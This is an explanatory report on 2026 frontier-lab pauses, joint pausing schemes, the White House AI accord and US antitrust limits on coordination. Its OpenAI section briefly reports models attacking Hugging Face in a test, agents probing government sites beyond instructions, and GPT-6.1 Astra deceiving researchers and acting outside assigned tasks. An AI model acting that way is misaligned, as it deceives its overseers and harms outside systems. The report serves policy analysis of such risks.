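According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic's evaluators come from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei says the accord, which Anthropic also signed, advocates similar steps for the whole industry. Signing it required little of the companies, and the expensive steps that drew public attention in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

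### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused first, stopping reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns a reward for doing them well. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that some of this training had restarted by August 19, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

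OpenAI paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quoted the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again.

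On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited a few extra weeks for an upgrade.

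Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or opens applications without permission. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that serves its customers well but endangers other people.

### Anthropic's delays

On November 30 Amodei announced or described four separate measures, which some news reports ran together:

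- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. This pushed back some launches.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
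- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later ones more capable.

Amodei said that he might extend the pretraining delay and that no incident had prompted it, unlike OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic has also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built computing clusters that few people can enter, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by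 at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explained that the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing how far Anthropic might fall behind its rivals, while Lifland was describing how much later dangerous capabilities might arrive anywhere in the world.

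The project's forecasters use a computer model of AI development in which AI does a growing share of the research. They run the model with and without a restriction and compare when AI reaches certain abilities. The inputs are very uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of answers, and the median is the middle one.

The delay has a small effect in this model because it holds up one training run while research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the AI models they already have, and they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. If the new AI model would make research 6% faster (an invented figure), 42 days of work with the old one would take about 39.6 days with the new one, so the six-week delay would set researchers back by about 2.4 days.

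The 14-day wait could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it with every major model, including later ones that speed up research much more. If a new model doubled the speed of research, 14 days without it would cost seven days of progress. Lifland estimated the effect of keeping up such waits throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
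|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same computer model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By these estimates, even the wait he wants to make compulsory would add much less time than that.

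These estimates depend heavily on how much AI will speed up AI research, which nobody knows. The AI Futures Project also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to stress how little smaller measures achieve. Still, Lifland volunteered that the estimate of two to three days was probably slightly too low. But the true figure might also be lower. If OpenAI is as close behind as the November rankings suggest, delaying Anthropic alone would barely change when the first lab builds a dangerous model.

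A delay can also be useful without changing that date. If 100 people spend six weeks on security and alignment instead of making models more capable, Anthropic gains nearly 12 person-years of safety work. Whether that is worth more than a few days depends on what they accomplish, and Anthropic has so far published more about the effort than the results.

### Which practices rivals copy

The spread of safety frameworks partly supports Amodei's argument. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But all three companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause, potentially the most expensive part of the frameworks.

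The waiting period Anthropic is trying is similarly limited, at less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop.

One reply is that a small experiment makes a larger rule easier to write. Anthropic will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities, and a legislature could learn from Anthropic's mistakes. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, also saw value in practicing. On this view, the experiment is useful even if OpenAI doesn't voluntarily copy the 14 days, because showing that a wait is workable makes it harder for rivals to call a legal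 requirement impossible.

### The price of going first

OpenAI's revenue was flat in the two months after its September pause, while its rivals' models improved. That fits the objection that a careful lab falls behind, but GPT-6.2's disappointing reception could explain it equally well. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay, so a delay doesn't automatically frighten investors. But rumors had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and some investors may have bought shares because its models seemed so powerful.

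In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to go further alone. If a fast race has an 80% chance of ending well with Anthropic in it and a 60% chance without it, Anthropic should ask everyone to slow down but keep up if they refuse. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but any lab can make the same argument by assuming that its own participation makes the race safer. The argument also explains why Anthropic's delays are so modest, since it implies that Anthropic should stop making sacrifices once they threaten its place at the front.

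### The value of a good name

The race to the top depends on a lab profiting from its good behavior, because that profit makes rivals want to copy it. Self-interest is therefore part of the strategy, although Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned. A good reputation becomes a problem when a lab can earn it without doing the safety work, because rivals will then copy only the announcement.

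Outsiders have trouble telling whether a pause is genuine. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. 刘 reported that after OpenAI's August pause, people online wondered whether labs would start blaming safety when a training run went badly. One reply was that an employee would expose a fake pause. Coxon's resignation shows that Anthropic's staff are willing to criticize the company in public, though he objected to its overall course and did not accuse it of faking anything. Embedded evaluators could also check such claims, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors change what banks do because the government can punish banks, and METR has no such power.

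Anthropic's reputation was also under strain when it announced the delay. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If the company was repairing its image, as a cynic would say, that would still support part of Amodei's theory, since it would mean that researchers and the public can penalize a lab for seeming careless, whether it is the leader or a rival.

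Such pressure comes and goes, and so do the pauses it produces. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume training, and Anthropic decides whether January is soon enough, so a rival considering its own delay can't count on either company to wait.

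## Can labs bind one another through joint or conditional commitments?

In a mutual commitment, each lab promises to hold back in exchange for the same promise from its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such promise from anyone when they paused in 2026. An agreement that labs could rely on has to settle six things:

- who must join before it takes effect
- what event triggers the duty to act, such as a model failing a safety test
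- what each member must then do, and for how long
- how the members establish that one of them has broken the agreement
- what happens to a member that has broken it
- how a member can leave, and how much notice it must give

A vague answer to any of these gives a lab under pressure a way out. If members must pause when a model is "dangerous", for example, each lab will decide for itself whether its model is dangerous. The notice period is easy to overlook, but without one, Birch could secretly prepare a large training run, start it the day it quits, and benefit from the months in which its rivals held back. If Birch has to give three months' notice, its rivals can prepare too.

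### A contract among five labs

Suppose Alder, Birch and three other labs are considering a joint limit on training. With no deal, all five race and each gets 0. If all five restrain themselves, each gains 2. A lab that restrains itself while another races loses 3. (The numbers are invented.)

If Alder holds back without a contract, it gains 2 if all four rivals do the same and loses 3 if any of them doesn't. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that all four will do so is above 60%. If the rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, each has to be at least 88% likely to hold back.

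A contract that takes effect only when all five labs have signed removes this risk. If one lab refuses, the contract binds nobody, and Alder gets 0, the same as if it had never signed. If all five sign and keep their word, Alder gets 2. Alder can therefore sign without guessing whether the others will, as long as it keeps racing until all five have signed. Economists call this condition a minimum participation clause.

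The clause also gives every lab a veto. If each of the five is 90% likely to sign, the chance that all of them do is only 59%. A lab might refuse because it is behind and wants to catch up first, or because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. It might also refuse to gain bargaining power. The other four stand to gain 8 between them, so the last lab to sign can demand almost that much in money, chips or a looser limit for itself. Russia was in a similar position in 2004, when the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases couldn't take effect without it. Russia ratified the treaty after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect, because several of the 44 named countries that must ratify it haven't done so.

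The labs could let the contract take effect with four signatures instead of five, which would raise the chance that it does from 59% to 92%. But with these payoffs a contract among four labs is worse than none, because the fifth would race and each member would lose 3. A lower requirement makes sense only if the lab left outside is too weak to do the others much harm. Even then, each lab may try to be the one that stays out, since it would benefit from the others' restraint without having to restrain itself.

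A lab can still cheat after all five have signed. Suppose a lab that secretly races while the other four hold back gets 4, which is 2 more than it would get by keeping the contract. Every lab knows that the other four face the same temptation.

One remedy is to cancel the contract when somebody cheats, so that everyone goes back to racing and gets 0. If the payoffs are monthly and the contract runs for two years, an honest member earns 2 a month, or 48 in total. A cheater earns 4 a month until its rivals notice, so it earns more than an honest member if they take more than a year. That limit would be shorter if labs valued early payoffs more than later ones.

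The other remedy is a penalty. In one month, a cheater gains 2 while each of the four honest labs falls from 2 to −3, a combined loss of 20. If a cheater had to compensate them in full, a detection chance of just over 10% would deter cheating. Labs could pay a deposit to a neutral party when they sign, so that nobody has to sue a rival for the money. But neither remedy works if the members cannot detect cheating.

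If the payoff from racing in secret were only 1, the labs would be in an assurance game. They could do without fines but would still need inspections to keep trusting one another.

### Punishment by rivals or by an institution

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of punishing labs that break a safety agreement. It extends the race model described earlier by letting two developers first agree to be safe, and the agreement counts only if both accept. A developer that declines can cut corners without punishment. One that accepts and then cuts corners is slowed down, either by its partner, which also loses some speed by punishing it, or by an institution outside the race.

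When the risk was low, most developers openly declined to sign. In the lower part of the "dilemma zone", where unsafe behavior otherwise spreads at everyone's expense, the most successful developers signed, kept their commitments to other signatories, punished signatories who broke theirs, and raced against developers who hadn't signed. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without signing. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

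Voluntary agreements also did better than punishing every unsafe developer, whatever it had promised. Blanket punishment discouraged risk-taking even where the risk was low enough for developers as a group to gain from it. As in the earlier paper, that judgment does not count harm to anyone outside the race.

The penalty had to slow the cheat more than it slowed the punisher. When it slowed both equally, some developers signed and then cheated. Safe behavior also spread less in the dilemma zone when the institution's penalty was weaker.

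The standard penalty was severe, cutting an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 times a safe developer's speed to half of it. No lab can do that to a rival. A lab could publicize the breach, and Han and colleagues suggest reputational damage as one possible sanction, but that is a much weaker punishment unless customers or investors care. A government that can restrict access to chips or data centers comes closer to being able to impose such a penalty.

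The model also makes cheating easy to see, and each race has only two developers, so no third lab can refuse to join an agreement. Han and colleagues expected similar results in races with more developers, but left agreements among larger groups to future work. The finding that punishment has to hurt the cheat more than the punisher probably applies to real labs, but the finding that rivals can punish as effectively as an institution is less likely to, because real rivals have so few ways to punish each other.

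### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

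Such a promise could reduce the danger more than a pause. It would turn a competitor into a helper and give the leader a larger lead, which in Armstrong's model makes the leader more careful. The rival also does not have to sign anything. However, the charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is about to succeed. The charter also sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were nearly tied in November 2026, so each company can also believe that it will succeed first, in which case the promise never applies.

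OpenAI may already have dropped its promise to step aside and help a rival. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*, and none mentions helping a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the charter containing the promise was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI had not clearly withdrawn it.

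In the new document, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". For a company of OpenAI's size, that is a more believable plan than to stop competing, since investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars would presumably object to helping a competitor win. The new plan is also vaguer than the old promise, which gave an example of a trigger.

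### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, set out the most detailed early plan for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

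Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in what makes the labs stop.

| Version | What makes the labs pause |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor shared by the developers, who all agree to pause if any one model fails |
| Legal requirement | A law that requires the tests and the pause |

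The scheme directly addresses the fear of falling behind, because a lab that finds a danger in its own model stops its rivals as well as itself. OpenAI's warning signs about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 did not oblige any rival to act, but under a pausing agreement they would have required every other member working toward similar abilities to stop.

A shared pause creates new problems, however. It tends to freeze the ranking, so a leader that is about to lose first place might welcome a failed test. A lab that is catching up has to stop because of a danger in someone else's model. All the labs also have a reason to choose tests that their models will pass. These problems are a reason to prefer a shared auditor to a simple contract, because the auditor can apply the same tests to everyone and has no product to release. If one lab's model failed, the auditor could also tell the other labs to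 stop without revealing details of the model.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic made a looser offer in *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and that labs need a way to verify that others have stopped. If labs had one, they expected that Anthropic would "slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

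The sentence only predicts Anthropic's behavior, so the company would break no promise by acting differently. Its conditions are also hard to meet. The essay calls for several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and any of them could refuse. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but they specified none of these. They also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a lab that continued while the others paused could take the lead.

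They thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company was leading. That is probably true of a long pause, but Anthropic's six-week training delay in November shows that it saw some value in unilateral restraint.

Critics doubted that the offer was serious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told people to ignore the rhetoric, calling a pause "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. The political economist Andrew Hall was more sympathetic, and thought the idea had recently become less far-fetched because Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis had all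 moved toward stronger reviews of new models.

The statement doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until someone invents a way to verify a pause. Anthropic also said it would research such methods and bring other AI companies into the discussion. Whether it does so will be better evidence of its intentions than the statement.

Rival labs have struggled with smaller agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies drafted contracts to test each other's models but then abandoned the deal. It involved only two companies and would not have limited how fast either developed AI.

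### The White House accord

In September 2026, a joint pause briefly seemed possible. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary one with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that consensus could be difficult. In an interview with Oreskovic, Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. The agreement that the companies signed on September 29, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, contained no pause. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.)

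The idea came from Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. He then drafted the text, according to reports summarized in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg, Amodei and Musk signed it, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

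The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their makers' intentions, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
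2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

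It originally gave no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published a timetable. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

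The accord answers some of the six questions at the start of this section much better than others.

| Part of an agreement | What the accord and its timetable provide |
|---|---|
| Who must join | Six companies signed, and no company's duties depend on what the others do |
| Trigger | Calendar dates for setting up the controls, but no danger level at which a company must stop |
| Duties | Four layers of control, with no limit on training or release |
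| Finding a breach | An auditor that each company hires for itself, reporting to that company's board |
| Consequence | No stated penalty |
| Leaving | Participation is voluntary, so a company can stop at any time |

The accord avoids the holdout problem because its duties are cheap. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for an auditor and a safety team without falling behind rivals that don't. It hardly faces Alder's loss of 3 for restraining itself while others race, so the companies didn't need a clause making each signature depend on the others. The lack of a penalty also matters less, since a company that fails to hire an auditor by December 31 will save little money and attract bad publicity.

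The duty to fix problems could be much more expensive. Suppose an auditor tells Alder in February that a finished model needs another month of work on safeguards. The accord expects Alder to fix the problem, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require Alder to hold the model back until then. Birch may not hear about the finding, because the report goes to Alder's board, so Alder is as tempted to release the model as before.

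### Who would enforce it

At the signing, Trump said that companies had to police themselves and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He was also considering a board of about ten people, which *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) described as a body to police the safety of AI tools. The task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, can ask companies whether they have met the December dates it agreed on, but the accord gives it no power to fine a company or stop a release.

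The government can hurt a company in other ways, as the Commerce Department did with its June order against Anthropic's models. A lab that embarrassed the president by breaking the accord might expect something similar. That possibility may encourage compliance, but it is a poor substitute for a stated penalty, because no company can tell which breaches the government would punish or whether it would treat rivals the same way.

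Courts could also add a penalty that the accord lacks. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. If a company ignored an auditor's warning about a fault, the auditor's report could be valuable evidence for people suing the company. This gives companies a reason to fix what auditors find, but also to hire auditors who find little or write vaguely.

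### The case for the accord

The accord's defenders can point first to its speed. The companies went from an idea at dinner to a signed text in about a week, and had dates for the main steps about two months later. Congress was not close to passing a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. In response to the complaint that the accord did too little, Zuckerberg said that "this is a start", and the December timetable partly supports him.

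The agreement also succeeded in bringing in Meta and xAI, which had rejected all or most of the European code of practice but have now agreed to outside audits alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tougher terms might have driven away the companies whose safety practices most need improvement, and all six can use the regular meetings to negotiate stricter standards later.

Public opinion may put some pressure on companies to keep their promises, since a company that openly abandoned its audits would take a political risk. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

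These are good reasons to prefer the accord to nothing, but it was easy to get wide membership quickly partly because the text left out the hardest parts. Six rivals could not have agreed on inspections, penalties and a limit on training in a week. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the accord as a success in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reported that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". If the administration shares Sacks's view, the accord could reduce the pressure for anything stronger.

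Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" can reduce the risks. That is too sweeping, since an audit can also reduce them by finding a dangerous fault that a company is willing to fix. But he is right that the accord does not change the race dynamics.

The companies could change that without starting again, because each is about to hire an auditor. If they hired the same one and agreed that a serious failure at any of them would stop comparable work at all six, they would have the third version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. However, competition law may not allow competitors to agree to delay their products.

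## Does competition law let labs agree on safety limits?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". If the six companies behind the White House accord agreed to all stop work whenever one of them failed a safety test, their customers, the federal government and the states could sue them under this law. Customers who win collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges over the most blatant agreements, for which executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

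Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that delays its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, doesn't break it, even if the lab hopes that rivals will follow. But a lab's own decision can be hard to separate from an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, applied the law to OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the charter mentions "case-by-case agreements". Carrying out the whole promise might therefore count as an agreement to withhold a product.

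Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against benefits such as better or cheaper products. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases. But a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals made such an agreement, the court won't consider their reasons for it.

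### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, agree to hold back their new models for a month. Both gain from the agreement, and each is tempted to cheat. Two cement makers that agree to produce less cement are in the same position. Competition law tries to stop the cement makers from cooperating because their customers pay for the extra profit. Alder and Birch can argue that their restraint also protects hospital patients, but their customers still have to wait a month for models the labs could have sold them.

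The features that make labs more likely to keep to an agreed pause also make the agreement easier to challenge in court. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties all help prove an agreement's existence and terms. A vague understanding would leave less evidence, but the labs would be more likely to break it.

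An agreement to limit research can violate antitrust law, just as an agreement to limit sales can. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled by promising to stop. Courts usually reserve per se treatment for kinds of agreement they know well, so labs could reasonably argue that an AI safety pause, which is new, should be judged under the rule of reason. A court applying that rule could still find the pause illegal.

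### The engineers' safety defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. A customer had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition would make engineering unsafe, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the Court didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. A defendant couldn't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful in its industry. Under the rule of reason, a court considers whether an agreement helps or hurts competition,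 not whether the public would be better off with less competition.

A lab executive who defended a joint pause by testifying that racing forces companies to skimp on testing would be repeating the engineers' defense.

Labs could point out that the engineers banned bidding on every project, however simple, while a pause could begin with a failed test and end when the developer fixed the fault. They could also argue that common tests improve the product and help customers compare suppliers. A court may consider these benefits to competition, but that argument is weaker for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the customer.

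Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing. That is possible, but the Court's reasoning in 1978 makes it less likely. The engineers also claimed to be protecting the public from the effects of competition, and the Court left it to Congress to decide whether to provide that protection.

### From incident reports to training limits

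The legal risk of an agreement depends mainly on how much it limits what each lab can sell or develop, though other details of the agreement can raise or lower the risk.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of safety incidents | Low | Labs keep competing as before, unless the reports also reveal prices or launch plans |
| Testing each other's models | Low to moderate | Tests can improve products, but access to unreleased models reveals a rival's plans |
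| Common safety standards | Moderate | Each lab still decides what to sell, but a standard can shut out a competitor |
| Agreed release delays | High | Customers wait because rivals have agreed to make them wait |
| Agreed limits on training | Highest | Rivals stop competing to improve their products, perhaps with no end date |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain the restriction. Commercial secrecy is at least as good an explanation, because neither company would want a rival to study its next product.

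Companies can use safety standards to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code, which many local governments adopt as law. They argued that plastic pipe was dangerous in fires, and they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing it. The association rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. If the leading labs wrote a standard that developers of open-weight models couldn't meet, those developers could bring a similar complaint. The labs would face less legal risk if independent experts wrote the standard and any developer could take part.

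Using a shared auditor reduces the legal risk of a joint pause but doesn't remove it. Each lab could sign its own contract with the auditor and none with a rival. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement to pause, but one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. Courts can treat rivals that knowingly coordinate through a common partner as having agreed with each other. The six companies behind the White House accord would therefore take much less legal risk by hiring the same auditor than by agreeing that its findings about one of them would stop the others.

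### Ways to lower the risk

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan | Customers and states can still sue, and a reply often takes months |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research gets the rule of reason, and damages no longer triple | The act excludes agreements that restrict output |
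| Agency guidance | Companies learn how federal enforcers view common kinds of cooperation | Courts, states and customers needn't follow it, and the agencies can withdraw it |
| Narrow waiver passed by Congress | Companies get a legal defense against federal, state and private claims | They may have to prove that they acted only for safety |
| Limit set by law | Each lab obeys the government, so there is no agreement to attack | Congress has to pass it |

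A business review suits a detailed plan, such as a scheme for joint testing, but it is too slow when engineers at two labs discover a shared vulnerability and need to talk that afternoon. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* criticizes both business reviews and the advisory opinions of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, on these grounds. But the delay isn't inevitable. In 2020 the two agencies promised to answer questions about cooperation against COVID-19 within seven days.

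The research act could cover joint experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of results. But it is designed for formal ventures that companies report to the government, which again suits planned projects better than urgent ones. Felstead proposed amending the act so that companies could restrict output for specific safety reasons, subject to a time limit and outside review.

Labs have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines even though he distrusts the labs' request for an exemption.

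Cybersecurity offers a precedent for going further. Companies were afraid to warn each other about hackers, so in April 2014 the agencies announced that competition law shouldn't prevent such warnings. Many companies were still unsure, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law that protected this kind of sharing.

On July 23, 2026, members of both parties introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help each other, or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. The cooperation would have to address one of six kinds of risk, including biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers.

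Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing these risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, which the department could ask a court to stop. The Just Security article, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, considers abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards. But the safeguards also make the bill less reassuring to companies. If Alder joined a pause because it was worried about safety, but its finance chief had written an email welcoming the savings, a court might find that safety wasn't its exclusive purpose.

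Felstead expects most of the antitrust difficulty to disappear if a statute orders each developer to stop at a certain level of danger. The leading labs can also ask Congress together for a limit on training that they couldn't agree on among themselves without antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that joint petitions to the government generally don't violate the Sherman Act. In November 2026, Amodei included speed limits and pacing among his five principles for legislation.

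Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability the way a law can. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, even if government employees had known and tacitly approved. President Trump's signature on the White House accord therefore gives the companies no immunity, although they hardly need it to agree on safety teams and audits.

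### The request for a waiver

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called some useful forms of coordination between labs "legally challenging" and said they would require government support. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he asked for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety and wrote that governments needed only to permit these talks, not join them. Permission to discuss safety is a smaller request than permission to agree on a slower pace, but much of the later argument conflated the two.

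Altman said two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman and Amodei may both have been right about the law, since labs can share safety research without a waiver but would take a large risk by agreeing to limit training.

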